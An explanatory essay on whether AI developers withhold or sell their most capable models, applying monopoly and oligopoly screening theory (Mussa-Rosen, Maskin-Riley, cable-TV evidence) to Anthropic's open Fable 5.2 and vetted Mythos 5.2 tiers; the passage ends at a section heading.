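# Access to the most capable AI models under monopoly and competition: is the top tier withheld or sold to everyone?

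## What does it mean to withhold the top tier, or to sell it to everyone?

Companies that build large AI models usually sell several versions at different prices. *The Inference Bottleneck* (2026), an economic study of AI markets, describes a newer and increasingly common practice of keeping a restricted version above the best one the public can buy. Economists have studied product ranges since the 1970s, for goods such as cars and software. Their work helps explain when a seller offers its best product to everyone and when it profits from excluding some buyers. AI adds a complication because some customers could do serious damage with the best product. Does competition between developers lead them to withhold the most capable version or to sell it to everyone?

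For example, the American developer Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on November 9, 2026. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), both are the same underlying model. Anyone who pays can use Fable, which has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology. These safeguards block the model's answers on dangerous subjects or pass the question to a weaker model. Mythos has looser safeguards in those two fields, and Anthropic sells it only to customers whose identity and purpose it has checked.

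Most customers would hardly notice the difference. Anthropic reported that more than 95% of sessions with Fable 5, the June 2026 version, never triggered the fallback to a weaker model. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports scores of 74.6% for Fable and 75.3% for Mythos on a test of scientific research tasks. The gap is much wider in offensive security work. Fable 5 made no progress on hacking tasks in Anthropic's own tests, which included no attempts to get around the safeguards.

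### Three meanings of "withhold"

Whether Anthropic withholds its top tier depends on what "withhold" means, and the word covers at least three decisions.

One decision is whether to build the best version at all. A developer can decide that a better model would not repay its cost, or it can build the model and use it only in-house. Outsiders see little of these decisions. The leading models' published scores date from their release, and Raschka (2026) cautions in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. The best model built can therefore be better than the best model on sale, and the public record does not show by how much.

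The developer also decides who may buy a model. Mythos 5.2 has a listed price, but only customers Anthropic has approved can buy it.

Price can also shut people out, without any list of approved customers. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it expected more demand than its computers could handle. It planned to include the model in ordinary subscriptions for two weeks, then remove it and charge subscribers for use until it had enough capacity to include the model again. Anyone could still have bought it under that plan, but presumably many subscribers would not have.

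A developer can widen access in one of these ways while restricting it in another. With the 5.2 release, Anthropic put a new model on sale and cut the price by a fifth, but it continued to choose who could use the version with looser safeguards.

### Price tiers and vetted tiers

A price tier is a version that anyone can buy at its listed price. A vetted tier is a version that the developer sells only to customers it has checked. Anthropic happens to sell the same model in both kinds of tier at once. Its "fast mode" produces answers up to 2.5 times faster for double the money, and Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists the same two prices for the restricted version as for the open one. (Developers charge by the token, a fragment of text about the length of a short word, with one rate for what the customer sends in and a higher one for what the model writes.)

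| Version | Who may buy | Price per million tokens, in / out |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.2 | anyone who pays | $8 / $40 |
| Fable 5.2, fast mode | anyone who pays | $16 / $80 |
| Mythos 5.2 | vetted customers | $8 / $40 |
| Mythos 5.2, fast mode | vetted customers | $16 / $80 |

Fast mode is available to anyone willing to pay its price. An impatient bank buys it and a hobbyist does not, and Anthropic doesn't need to know what kind of customer each one is. Access to Mythos requires approval based on who the buyer is. A company that offered ten times the list price would still need approval, and approved companies pay no premium.

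Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out what the check covers, which does not include the customer's budget. Applicants prove their identity, describe their security work and vouch for their own security controls. Anthropic then places them at one of three levels of access. Individuals, such as people who hunt for software flaws for bounties, can get only the lowest level. Anthropic and the US government together review every organisation seeking the highest. Anthropic also considers whether someone could force the customer to hand over access, and it takes more care with organisations that mainly serve armies, intelligence agencies or police.

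The classic theory of product ranges, which describes a top tier sold to everyone, assumes that the seller cannot tell buyers apart before the sale or stop them from reselling, so the seller posts a price list and lets them choose. A vetted tier works only if the seller can tell buyers apart and keep them from passing the product on. This is why Anthropic's programme requires an approved security firm to get separate permission before it uses the model to serve its own clients, and why, in the one kind of service now open to applications, those clients may never prompt the model or see its raw output.

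A vetted tier can also cost more than the version sold to everyone. Mythos Preview, which came before this pair, was available only to chosen partners, who paid more than twice what Fable 5 later cost.

### Quality, buyers and costs

Mussa and Rosen (1978), in *Monopoly and Product Quality*, the article from which most of this literature descends, simplify drastically by describing each version of a product with a single number, its quality, *q*. Every buyer prefers higher quality or, as *Screening with Product Mismatch* (2026) puts it, quality is something "all buyers rank alike". A laptop's memory fits this definition, since everyone prefers more of it, all else equal, but its color doesn't, because some buyers prefer red and others blue.

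AI models only roughly fit the assumption that all buyers rank products in the same order. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee reports scores on an index that the research group Epoch AI compiles from many tests. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led Anthropic's Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 overall but trailed 164 to 167 in software engineering, so a mathematician and a programmer could reasonably rank them differently. The assumption fits better within one developer's range. Nobody is worse off with Anthropic's Mythos than with Fable, though a novelist would gain nothing from switching.

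Buyers differ in how much they would pay for one more unit of quality. This amount is the buyer's type, written θ, which the buyer knows and the seller does not. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, finds that Fable 5.2 is not meaningfully better than Anthropic's Opus 5.5 for most purposes but is clearly better for long or difficult tasks. Someone who uses it to plan holidays therefore has a low θ, while someone who uses it to redesign a chip has a high one. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, likewise say that Fable 5.2 is already not worth its price for many tasks.

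Since the seller cannot see θ, it uses screening, which means offering a menu of versions and prices so that buyers sort themselves by type. Suppose a law firm values each unit of quality at $30 a month and a student values it at $10, and the seller has a top version of quality 5 and a basic one of quality 2. If the seller could tell the buyers apart, it would charge the firm $150 for the top version and the student $20 for the basic one. But if both versions are open to everyone at those prices, the firm will prefer the basic version, which is worth $60 to it and so leaves it a gain of $40, while the top version leaves it none. To sell the firm the top version, the seller must cut its price to $110. The $40 that the firm keeps is its information rent, the surplus a seller must leave to buyers who value quality highly so that they do not switch to a cheaper version.

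Now suppose the seller makes the basic version worse. At quality 1, the student will pay only $10 for it. But the law firm would now gain only $20 by switching to it, so the top version can sell for $130. The seller loses $10 on the student and gains $20 on the firm. It makes the student's version worse so that the firm will pay more. Economists call a lower tier made by removing something from a better product a damaged good, or more neutrally a degraded version.

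How far a seller goes with this depends on how many buyers there are of each kind. A buyer's virtual value is the buyer's type minus the information rent the seller must leave to keener buyers in order to serve this one. With one student for each law firm, every unit of quality in the basic version earns $10 from the student but costs the seller $20 in rent. The student's virtual value is therefore minus $10, and the seller would do better to drop the basic version. With five students for each firm, the $20 in rent comes to $4 per student, so each student's virtual value is $6 and the students are worth serving.

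Fable 5.2 is the same model as Mythos 5.2 with some of its answers removed, so it resembles the degraded basic version in the example. But the seller in the example degrades the basic version to charge more for the full one, whereas Anthropic charges the same for both, so the restriction does not raise the list price of Mythos.

The example left out costs, which are of two kinds. Unit cost is the cost of supplying one more customer at a given quality. Development cost is the one-off cost of achieving that quality. *Screening in Digital Monopolies* (Dall'Ara and Sartori, 2024) contrasts cars with software. A carmaker pays for alloy wheels on every car that has them, whereas a software firm pays once to write the program and can then copy or degrade it for almost nothing. An AI model is in between. Training it is a one-off expense, but each answer uses computing time, which is why Anthropic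 had to ration Fable 5 among subscribers.

The last kind of loss is misuse harm, which is damage to outsiders from a buyer's use of a model. If a criminal group pays for a model and uses it to break into a hospital's computers, the hospital and its patients bear the loss. Neither the buyer nor the seller pays for this damage unless the law or reputation makes them. A price tier is a poor defence against misuse harm. Anthropic expects people who stand to profit from cyberattacks to be strongly motivated to get past its safeguards, and such people may well have a high θ. If the price of the most dangerous version rose, they could be among the last customers to leave.

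### One seller, a few, or many

In a monopoly, one firm sells the product and buyers have no alternative. In perfect competition, there are many sellers and new ones can enter freely, so none can charge more than cost. In Mussa and Rosen's version, the price of every quality equals its unit cost. Competition among a few firms lies between these extremes, with each firm large enough that its prices and products affect what the others can sell.

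The market for the most capable AI models is of this middle kind. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, names one model from Anthropic and one from OpenAI as the top two on Epoch AI's index. Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run, are behind them. On December 3, 2026, the best of these was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from China. Raschka gives it 337 points on an index of progress, against 368 for Fable 5.2, and calculates that Fable 5.1 had reached the same score 93 days before that date. The lag was 64 days when Kimi's weights came out and has grown since because no better open-weight model has appeared.

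A leading developer therefore has a monopoly only over the quality its rivals can't supply. If a rival sells quality 4 at cost, the law firm, which values each unit of quality at $30, will pay at most $30 more for the leader's quality 5. With no rival and no cheaper version of its own on sale, the leader could have charged $150. In Dall'Ara and Sartori's model of goods that cost nothing to copy, the leader has to give away any quality that a competitor could also supply, and it earns money only on what it alone can offer. Answers from an AI model do cost something to produce, so the price of a matched quality would fall only to unit cost.

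Leads also shrink as rivals do their own research. Some rivals also use distillation, which means training a model on a better model's answers. Anthropic says it has identified large-scale attempts to do this, and preventing it is one reason Fable 5 passes suspicious requests to a weaker model.

However, an overall index can mislead about a vetted tier, because the lead that matters there is the one in the restricted field. Anthropic lists a cybersecurity score of 76.3% for Mythos 5.2 beside 61% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber, but the two scores come from different sets of tasks, so the gap does not measure a lead.

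### Two intuitions about competition

Many people expect competition to push every capability onto the market. Their argument assumes that a rival has the capability and is willing to sell it. A developer that refused a paying customer would then lose that customer to the rival, which would spend the revenue on its next model, so a developer that foresaw this would not refuse. Open-weight models add to the pressure because their makers cannot choose who downloads them. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, report a fear that such models will turn AI into a commodity and wipe out the leading laboratories' margins. *The Inference Bottleneck* also offers some support for the expectation, noting that restricted programmes tend to move towards general availability and that ordinary models catch up with what was once special.

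The opposite intuition is that a firm restricts its best product whenever that is profitable, whether or not it has rivals. The law firm and the student are one example. *The Inference Bottleneck* gives another, in which a developer that also sells finished products, such as a coding tool, withholds its strongest model from companies whose tools compete with its own. Here competition is the reason for the restriction. The objection is that this works only while those companies cannot get an equally good model elsewhere, and a lead of two or three months leaves little time to profit from it.

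The two views conflict less than they seem, because they are often about different decisions. Competition may well lower the price of models that every developer can already make, yet have little effect on who gets access to a model that only one can make. As usually stated, neither view accounts for harm from misuse. A developer that expects some of that harm to lead to lawsuits or damage its reputation has a reason to refuse customers no matter how much they would pay, while a rival that expects no such consequences lacks that reason and may welcome them.

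## Who gets the best version from a monopolist, and who gets it under perfect competition?

In both monopoly and perfect competition, the two cases economists can solve exactly, anyone can buy the best version, but only the buyers who care most about quality choose it. Compared with perfect competition, a monopolist charges those buyers more and sells everyone else either a worse version or nothing.

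### Costs and competitive prices

Mussa and Rosen assume that each buyer wants at most one unit of the product. A buyer of type θ who pays a price P for quality q gains

θq − P

and a buyer who stays out of the market gains zero. The seller knows only how many buyers there are of each type.

Supplying one customer with quality q costs C(q). This cost rises faster as quality increases, so the step from good to excellent costs more than the step from poor to fair. The cost per customer does not depend on how many customers the seller has or which other versions it offers. For example, if C(q) = q²/2, a version of quality 0.5 costs 0.125 per customer, and a version of quality 1 costs four times as much, 0.5. The marginal cost, meaning the cost per unit of adding a little more quality, is then q.

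Under perfect competition, each version sells at its unit cost. Each buyer chooses the quality at which a small improvement would cost as much as it is worth to them, which is where marginal cost equals θ. With this cost function, a buyer of type θ buys quality q = θ and pays θ²/2. Every buyer therefore gets the efficient quality, since a better version would add more to cost than to the buyer's value, and a worse one would save less than the buyer loses.

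### Why a monopolist makes the lower version worse

The example of the law firm and the student showed why a seller may degrade its basic version, but it assumed that quality cost nothing to supply. The seller had no reason to stop halfway, because adding quality to the basic version was profitable either at every level or at none. When quality costs money, the seller degrades the basic version only up to a point.

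For example, a casual buyer with θ = 0.6 and a keen one with θ = 1 would buy qualities 0.6 and 1 under competition. A monopolist who could tell them apart would sell them the same versions at the most each would pay, 0.36 and 1. With a public price list, however, the keen buyer would take the cheaper version and gain 0.6 − 0.36 = 0.24. To sell the keen buyer the better version, the monopolist has to leave them the same gain, so it cuts the price to 0.76.

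Now the monopolist trims the basic version from 0.6 to 0.59. The casual buyer pays 0.006 less, but the version also costs 0.00595 less to supply, so the monopolist loses only 0.00005. The basic version is now less attractive to the keen buyer, so the monopolist can raise the price of the better version by 0.004, which is 80 times the loss on the basic one.

Further cuts to the basic version's quality lose the monopolist more profit from casual buyers, because they remove quality that those buyers value well above its cost. If there are as many casual buyers as keen ones, the monopolist stops at quality 0.2. With ten casual buyers for each keen one, it stops at 0.56, and if keen buyers outnumber casual ones by more than three to two, it drops the basic version. The better version stays at quality 1 in all these cases, because there are no even keener buyers whom the monopolist could charge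 more by making that version worse.

The idea that a profit-seeking monopolist supplies too little quality at the bottom of its range is much older than the mathematics used to model it. *Nonlinear Pricing in Oligopoly* (Gomes, Lozachmeur and Maestri, 2022) traces it to Jules Dupuit in 1849.

### The rule for many types of buyer

In a real market there are many types. Let F(θ) be the share of buyers whose type is below θ, and let f(θ) measure how densely buyers cluster at θ. Suppose the monopolist slightly improves the version it sells to buyers at θ. Those buyers will pay θ for each extra unit of quality, which brings in θ × f(θ). But everyone keener than θ, a share 1 − F(θ) of the market, now has a better fallback, and the monopolist must leave all of them more surplus to keep them where they are. Subtracting that loss and dividing by f(θ) gives the virtual value, the net revenue from improving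 the version for one buyer of type θ:

θ − (1 − F(θ)) / f(θ)

The monopolist raises the quality it offers each type of buyer until marginal cost equals this virtual value, whereas competition would raise it until marginal cost equals θ. As with the student, the monopolist sells nothing to any buyer whose virtual value is negative.

The subtracted term is positive for every buyer except the keenest. Nobody is keener than that buyer, so 1 − F(θ) is zero and virtual value equals type. The monopolist therefore sells the keenest buyer the same quality that competition would supply, a result economists call "no distortion at the top".

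The rule needs a correction when the number of buyers drops quickly as θ rises, because virtual value can then fall. The monopolist cannot make keener buyers take a worse version than less keen ones, so it sells them all a single version and sets that version's marginal cost equal to their average virtual value. Mussa and Rosen prove that the monopolist never groups the keenest buyers together in this way.

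### A worked example

Suppose buyers' types are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Then F(θ) = θ and f(θ) = 1, so virtual value is θ − (1 − θ), or 2θ − 1. With the cost function q²/2, the monopolist sells quality q = 2θ − 1. Quality falls to zero at θ = 0.5, so the less keen half of buyers buy nothing, though they would all have bought something under competition.

The monopolist's prices depend on the surplus it has to leave buyers. A buyer of type θ above 0.5 keeps a surplus of (θ − 0.5)², so the monopolist charges q/2 + q²/4 for quality q. Under perfect competition, the price is q²/2.

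| Buyer's type θ | Competition: quality and price | Monopoly: quality and price | Buyer's gain under competition | Buyer's gain under monopoly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.4 for 0.08 | buys nothing | 0.08 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 for 0.18 | 0.2 for 0.11 | 0.18 | 0.01 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 for 0.32 | 0.6 for 0.39 | 0.32 | 0.09 |
| 1.0 | 1.0 for 0.50 | 1.0 for 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

The buyer who values quality most gets quality 1 under both monopoly and competition, but pays the monopolist 0.75 instead of 0.5. The buyer at 0.8 pays more under monopoly than under competition and gets a worse version.

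If the top tier means the best version on sale, both a monopolist and competitive firms sell it to some buyers but not to everyone. None of them builds anything better than quality 1, because even the buyer who values quality most values a further improvement at less than it costs.

Under competition most people pass up the best version because the extra quality is not worth its cost to them. Giving it to everyone would be wasteful. It costs 0.5 per customer and is worth 0.5 to the average buyer, so the whole market would produce no net benefit. (This argument depends on quality costing money for each customer. If a developer can copy its best version for free, it saves nothing by giving anyone less.)

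In this example, monopoly halves the share of buyers who get any given quality or better. Quality of 0.8 or more reaches 20% of buyers under competition and 10% under monopoly. The monopolist still sells the best version to anyone willing to pay 0.75, and upgrading from quality 0.8 to quality 1 costs 0.19, compared with 0.18 under competition. The monopolist's prices are highest relative to cost at the bottom of the range, where a version of quality 0.2 sells for 0.11 instead of the competitive price of 0.02.

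Total surplus, the combined gain to buyers and sellers, is 1/6 under competition and 1/8 under monopoly, a quarter less. Half of that loss comes from buyers who drop out and half from buyers who settle for worse versions. Buyers receive the whole surplus under competition but only 1/24 under monopoly, a quarter as much, while the monopolist takes 1/12.

The keenest buyer gets the same quality under monopoly as under competition, but has the largest individual loss, 0.25 compared with 0.08 for the buyer at 0.4. Mussa and Rosen show that, in general, a buyer's loss from monopoly grows with θ. However, the keenest buyer loses the smallest share of the competitive gain, at one half. The buyer at 0.6 loses nearly all of it, and everyone below 0.5 loses all of it.

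How many buyers the monopolist turns away depends heavily on how much the buyers differ. Schlom (2024), in *Essays on Constrained Mechanism Design and Regulation*, uses the same cost function with types spread evenly between 2 and 3, so even the least keen buyer cares a good deal about quality. The monopolist then serves everyone, selling qualities from 1 to 3. Competition would supply only 2 to 3, so the versions below 2 exist only because of the monopoly. Monopoly reduces total surplus by about 5%, compared with 25% when types run from 0 to 1.

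### Usage limits and volume discounts

AI developers sell quantity as well as quality, and the same reasoning applies to both. *Monopoly with Incomplete Information* (Maskin and Riley, 1984) studies a monopolist who sells a single product to light and heavy users and cannot tell them apart. The monopolist offers packages, each with a fixed number of units at a fixed price. Only the heaviest users buy the efficient amount, where one more unit would be worth just what it costs to supply, and everyone else buys less than would be efficient for them.

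The figures from the quality example carry over almost unchanged. Suppose that extra units cost nothing to supply, and that the value a user of type θ places on additional usage starts at θ per unit and falls steadily to zero at θ units. A user of type 0.6 would then want 0.6 units. The monopolist sells that user only 0.2 units for 0.09, or 0.45 per unit, and sells the heaviest user a full unit for 0.25. Maskin and Riley prove that such quantity discounts are always profitable at the upper end of the market, and under fairly mild conditions throughout it.

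The same logic applies to a usage limit on a cheap plan. The limit keeps heavy users from taking that plan, so it can be profitable even when the seller has spare capacity. Anthropic planned to ration Fable 5 among subscribers for a different reason, citing a shortage of computing power. The two kinds of limit look alike from outside, but a limit due to scarcity should loosen when new capacity arrives and should affect expensive plans too. A limit meant to sort customers should stay on the cheap plans even after capacity grows, and spare the most expensive one.

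Maskin and Riley find that when buyers choose both quality and quantity, the seller does best by offering bundles in which the better version comes in larger amounts. It gains nothing from a separate discount schedule for each quality. A subscription that combines the best model with the highest usage allowance is an example of such a bundle.

A monopolist offers a kind of volume discount on quality by charging a smaller percentage markup on better versions. In the worked example, the price per unit of quality rises from 0.55 for the version of quality 0.2 to 0.75 for the best version, but the cost per unit rises faster. The poor version therefore sells at 5.5 times its cost and the best version at 1.5 times. The monopolist still earns the most money per customer on the best version.

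### Price ceilings and minimum quality

If monopoly harms buyers through high prices and poor lower tiers, a regulator might cap the price or set a minimum quality standard. *Monopoly and Quality Distortion* (Besanko, Donnenfeld and White, 1987) finds that a price cap leads the monopolist to improve the low-end versions, and that a mild enough cap raises total welfare. It finds the effect of a quality standard uncertain, because the standard may push some buyers out of the market.

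A monopolist degrades the lower tiers so that it can charge more for the top one. A price ceiling limits what it can charge at the top, which weakens its reason to degrade the lower tiers but also removes its reward for supplying the best version. *The Multiproduct Firm, Quality Choice, and Regulation* (Besanko, Donnenfeld and White, 1988) finds that a price ceiling lowers the quality sold to the buyers who value quality most, whereas a minimum quality standard does not change it.

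In the worked example, suppose a regulator caps the price at 0.565, about a quarter below what the monopolist was charging for its best version. The monopolist responds by cutting the quality of that version from 1 to 0.81 and selling it to the keenest tenth of buyers. The versions below it improve by only 0.01. The cap recovers less than 1% of the surplus that monopoly had destroyed, and the keenest buyer ends up slightly worse off than without it, despite the lower price.

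A ban on versions below quality 0.4 has the opposite effect. It leaves the quality and price of the best version unchanged. Buyers with types between 0.6 and 0.7 get a better version than before, but those between 0.5 and 0.6, a tenth of the market, now buy nothing. Total surplus falls from 0.125 to 0.123.

In Schlom's calculations, price caps also recover little of the lost surplus. In the example with types between 2 and 3, a cap recovers 0.4% of it, while a subsidy paid to the monopolist as a percentage of each sale recovers 40% but costs public money.

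Mäkimattila (2025), in *Inequality-Aware Regulation*, asks what a regulator should do if it cares more about poor buyers than rich ones and knows less about demand than the firm does. When many buyers value quality highly, the best policy is to make the firm offer a basic version below cost and let it set its own prices for premium versions. The basic version is then better than an unregulated monopolist would supply, but still worse than the efficient one, because a gap in quality keeps richer buyers paying for the premium versions. When few buyers value quality highly, the regulator should make the firm sell every version at cost plus a fixed fee.

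### When the result fails

The monopolist degrades its lower tiers only because it cannot tell buyers apart. If it knew each buyer's type, it would sell each one the quality they would get under competition and charge its full value to them, θ². Total surplus would return to 1/6, and the seller would take all of it. A developer that vets its customers learns more about them than an ordinary seller does. It could in principle use that information to set individual prices, although Anthropic lists one price for all its vetted customers.

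Individual prices would also require the seller to prevent resale, as a vetted tier does. The public menu of qualities doesn't require this, because everyone faces the same prices and two copies of a basic version do not add up to the best one. Volume discounts are easier to get around because, as Maskin and Riley point out, small buyers can band together or an entrepreneur can buy in bulk for them, though either scheme takes some coordination.

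The theory also ranks all versions on a single scale of quality. Mussa and Rosen expected their results to hold with several dimensions of quality, as long as the same buyers value all of them most. If one group wants speed and another wants accuracy, the answer depends on how those tastes are related across buyers. Mussa and Rosen still saw little reason to doubt that a monopolist would generally push quality down. Maskin and Riley were more cautious, and warned that it would not be easy to let buyers differ in even two ways that the seller cannot observe.

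The result depends more on a less visible assumption in the formula θq − P, that a buyer who values the product more as a whole also values each improvement to it more. Srinagesh and Bradburd (1989), in *Quality Distortion by a Discriminating Monopolist*, drop this assumption and reach very different conclusions about how the monopolist distorts quality. de Meza (1997), in *Product diversity under monopoly*, shows that mildly relaxing Mussa and Rosen's assumption about preferences is enough for a monopolist's range to include higher qualities than a competitive industry would sell.

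Suppose a hospital needs an AI model to sort its incoming mail. Any working model is worth 12 to it, and each unit of quality adds 1. A design studio places no value on a model merely working, but values each unit of quality at 3. A model of quality q costs q²/2 to supply, as before. Under competition, the hospital buys quality 1 and the studio buys quality 3.

A monopolist who sold those same two versions could charge the studio 9. But the hospital would value the studio's version at 15, so it would gain 6 by buying it, and the monopolist would have to leave it the same gain on its own version. If the monopolist raises the quality of the studio's version to 5, the studio will pay 15 for it, but the hospital will value it at only 17, so the hospital's gain from switching shrinks to 2. The monopolist's profit on the studio falls from 4.5 to 2.5, while its profit on the hospital rises from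 6.5 to 10.5. The monopolist therefore sells a version much better than any available under competition, because the higher price makes the studio's version less attractive to the hospital.

This case requires customers who would pay a lot for a model but care little how good it is. Some businesses with simple, high-volume tasks may fit that description, but how many do is an empirical question. If there are many, "no distortion at the top" is a poor guide, and a monopolist may offer a more capable model than competitors would.

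The model also includes only buyers and sellers, so quality 1 is efficient for the keenest buyer only if that buyer's use of it harms nobody else.

Finally, buyers in Mussa and Rosen's monopoly can only buy from the monopolist or go without, and evidence from American cable television suggests that this matters a great deal. Each larger bundle of cable channels contained the smaller ones, so the bundles fit a single scale of quality unusually well. In *Monopoly Quality Degradation and Regulation in Cable Television*, Crawford and Shum (2007) estimated that cable companies had degraded quality by at least 11% to 45%. These estimates of the effect's size assume that Mussa and Rosen's model is right.

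Crawford, Shcherbakov and Shum (2019), in *Quality Overprovision in Cable Television Markets*, took account of the satellite companies that competed with cable at the high end between 1997 and 2006. They found that cable bundles were 23% to 55% better than the socially best level and 33% to 74% more expensive, and that customers would have preferred smaller bundles at lower prices. When they removed the satellite companies from their calculations, the cable companies degraded quality instead.

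## What happens when only a few rivals compete on quality?

When a market has only a few sellers, each seller's best choice of quality depends on what the others sell. The firm with the best product usually sells it to more buyers, and at a lower price, than a monopolist would. A rival that could match that product may prefer not to, because two firms selling the same thing would undercut each other until the price fell to cost.

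### Why two firms avoid selling the same quality

Suppose buyers' types are spread evenly between 1 and 3, and supplying a customer costs nothing at any quality. One firm, the leader, sells quality 2, and another, the follower, sells quality 1. A buyer of type θ values the leader's product at 2θ and the follower's at θ, so the buyer chooses the leader whenever θ is greater than the difference between the two prices.

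A firm that raises its price earns more from each customer it keeps but loses some to the other firm. Neither firm can gain by changing its own price when the leader charges 5/3 and the follower charges 1/3. The leader's product then costs 4/3 more, so the 83% of buyers who value its extra quality at more than 4/3 choose it, and the other 17% choose the follower's.

A monopolist that owned both products would sell only the better one, at a price of 3, to 75% of buyers. It would gain nothing by also selling quality 1. *The Economics of Product-Line Restrictions* (Hermalin and Katz, 2006) proves that a monopolist offers a single quality when every quality costs the same to supply and each buyer's value rises in proportion to quality.

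If two firms both offered quality 2, they would undercut each other until the price reached cost, which is zero here, and everyone would get the best version.

| Sellers | Buyers who get quality 2 | Price of quality 2 | Average gain per buyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| One firm owns both products | 75% | 3 | 1.13 |
| Leader sells quality 2, follower quality 1 | 83% | 1.67 | 2.36 |
| Two firms both sell quality 2 | 100% | 0 | 4 |

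Buyers do best when both firms sell quality 2, but the firms then earn nothing, so the follower prefers to sell a lower quality. Hermalin and Katz credit Shaked and Sutton (1982) with the general argument that firms choosing quality before price will choose different qualities to soften price competition.

Champsaur and Rochet (1989) extended the argument to firms that sell several versions. If the leader in the example also launched a product of quality 1, the price of that quality would fall to zero. The leader would have to cut the price of its better product to 1.5, and its profit would drop by about a fifth. The leader therefore earns more by leaving the bottom of the market to the follower.

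The follower may even want to be far behind. Both prices in the example are proportional to the gap in quality, so if the follower raised its quality from 1 to 1.5 at no cost, both prices and its profit would halve. Its most profitable quality is 0.5, a quarter of the leader's. With the follower at 0.5, the leader could charge 2.5, and the average buyer's gain would fall from 2.36 to 1.54.

There is also no room for a third firm. The firm with the worst product would sell nothing, even at a price of zero, because the other two would set prices low enough to keep every buyer. A wider spread of buyer types would leave room for more firms.

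All this assumes that the follower cannot change its product's quality once prices are set. If it had a product of quality 2 in reserve, it could undercut the leader's price of 5/3 slightly, win the whole market and earn about 30 times as much, at least until the leader responded. The assumption fits an AI developer that has not trained a better model, but not one that keeps such a model in-house and could release it next week. In this theory, a follower therefore has a reason not to build a top model, but a much weaker reason to withhold one it has already built.

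The result also depends on firms competing on price. Hermalin and Katz point to De Fraja (1996), who found that firms offer identical ranges when they compete by choosing how much to supply. Suppose each firm in the example first decides how many customers it can serve, and prices then adjust until both sell out. Each firm would build enough capacity to serve half the market with quality 2, so everyone would get the best version at a price of 2. Neither firm would add capacity, because doing so would make the price collapse. A developer short of computing power, as Anthropic was when it launched Fable 5, may be closer to this case.

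In Hermalin and Katz's model, two firms each sell both a high-quality and a low-quality product, and the high-quality one costs more to supply. A rule limiting each firm to one quality always lowers total surplus, in some cases because the firms stop competing directly.

### When buyers also prefer one brand

The analysis so far has assumed that buyers care only about quality and price. In practice, many also prefer one company to another out of habit or taste, which lets two firms sell the same quality without competing away all their profit.

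Suppose two firms can supply any quality q at a cost of q²/2 per customer, and buyers' types run from 2 to 3. Each firm's most loyal buyers would pay 0.2 more for its product than for the same product from its rival. The other buyers are spread evenly between these two extremes, and loyalty is unrelated to type. Each firm then does best to sell every version at cost plus a fixed fee of 0.2.

At those prices, buyers pay only the firm's extra cost for a better version, so everyone chooses the efficient quality. The firm earns 0.2 from each customer whichever version they choose, so it gains nothing by moving customers to the expensive version and has no reason to degrade the cheap one.

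Yang and Ye (2008), in *Nonlinear pricing, market coverage, and competition*, attribute this result to Rochet and Stole (2002) and to Armstrong and Vickers (2001). It contrasts sharply with what a monopolist would do with buyers of the same types and no brand loyalty:

| Buyer | Monopoly: quality and price | Two brands: quality and price |
|---|---|---|
| Least keen (θ = 2) | 1 for 2.00 | 2 for 2.20 |
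| Keenest (θ = 3) | 3 for 7.00 | 3 for 4.70 |

The buyer most willing to pay for quality gets the same product as under monopoly for a third less. The buyer least willing to pay for it spends slightly more than under monopoly but gets twice the quality. Comparing only the lowest prices would make it look as if competition had hurt this second buyer.

The result holds only if even the least keen buyers are worth serving. If types ran from 0 to 1 instead, a buyer at 0.5 would gain only 0.125 from a product sold at cost. That is less than the fee of 0.2, so this buyer would buy nothing. The firms would then want to offer such buyers something cheaper, and would again face the problem of keen buyers switching to it.

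Yang and Ye find that two competing firms serve more types of buyer than a monopolist that owns both brands, and degrade quality less. The buyers who value quality most still get the efficient quality.

However, adding competitors doesn't always help. Yang and Ye find that when there are already enough firms, another one extends service to less keen buyers and reduces quality degradation. When competition is weak, adding a firm makes each firm serve fewer types of buyer, and the effect on quality varies across buyers. A second or third seller may therefore help the least keen buyers less than the comparison with monopoly suggests.

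### When buyers do not see every offer

Firms can also keep some market power when buyers do not know about every alternative. *Competitive Screening under Heterogeneous Information* (Garrett, Gomes and Maestri, 2018) models a market in which buyers have no favourite brand, but each sees only a random sample of the firms' menus and picks the best offer in it. In the model, more competition means that buyers tend to see more menus.

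When only a few rivals compete on quality, identical firms choose different menus of versions and prices. Some are generous to every type of buyer and sell a lot at a low margin, while others are stingy and sell mainly to buyers who have seen no better offer. Both strategies earn the same profit. The more generous firms charge less for their best version and offer a better cheap version.

Competition for keen buyers improves the cheap version because a better deal on the best version makes them less tempted to switch to the cheap one. In the monopoly example, with equal numbers of casual buyers (θ = 0.6) and keen buyers (θ = 1), the monopolist sells the casual buyer quality 0.2 for 0.12 and the keen buyer quality 1 for 0.92, which leaves the keen buyer a gain of 0.08. If rivals' offers force the firm to cut the price of its best version to 0.76, the keen buyer gains 0.24. The firm can then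 raise the cheap version to the efficient quality of 0.6 and charge 0.36 for it. The keen buyer still has no reason to switch, since the cheap version would also give a gain of 0.24.

The price of the cheap version triples, but so does its quality. In Garrett and colleagues' full model, casual buyers are better off because firms compete for them too. Once the cheap version is close to its efficient quality, further competition lowers its price.

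Garrett and colleagues also predict that firms earn more per sale on their best version than on the cheap one. The margin is the same on every version if brand loyalty is worth the same amount of money to every buyer, as in the example with two brands. Garrett and colleagues cite studies of European cars and personal computers that found higher markups on premium versions, which supports their model over the model with equal margins.

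Garrett and colleagues also cite evidence from American airlines in an earlier version of their paper, from 2016. They report that when a new airline entered a route, the spread of its competitors' ticket prices narrowed, mostly because the most expensive tickets became cheaper. The effect was largest on routes likely to have many business travellers. There is less evidence on quality. Airlines were more punctual on routes with more competition, but Garrett and colleagues knew of no study of how competition affected the restrictions attached to cheap tickets. Such a study would be a more direct test.

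### Measurements from coffee shops and cable television

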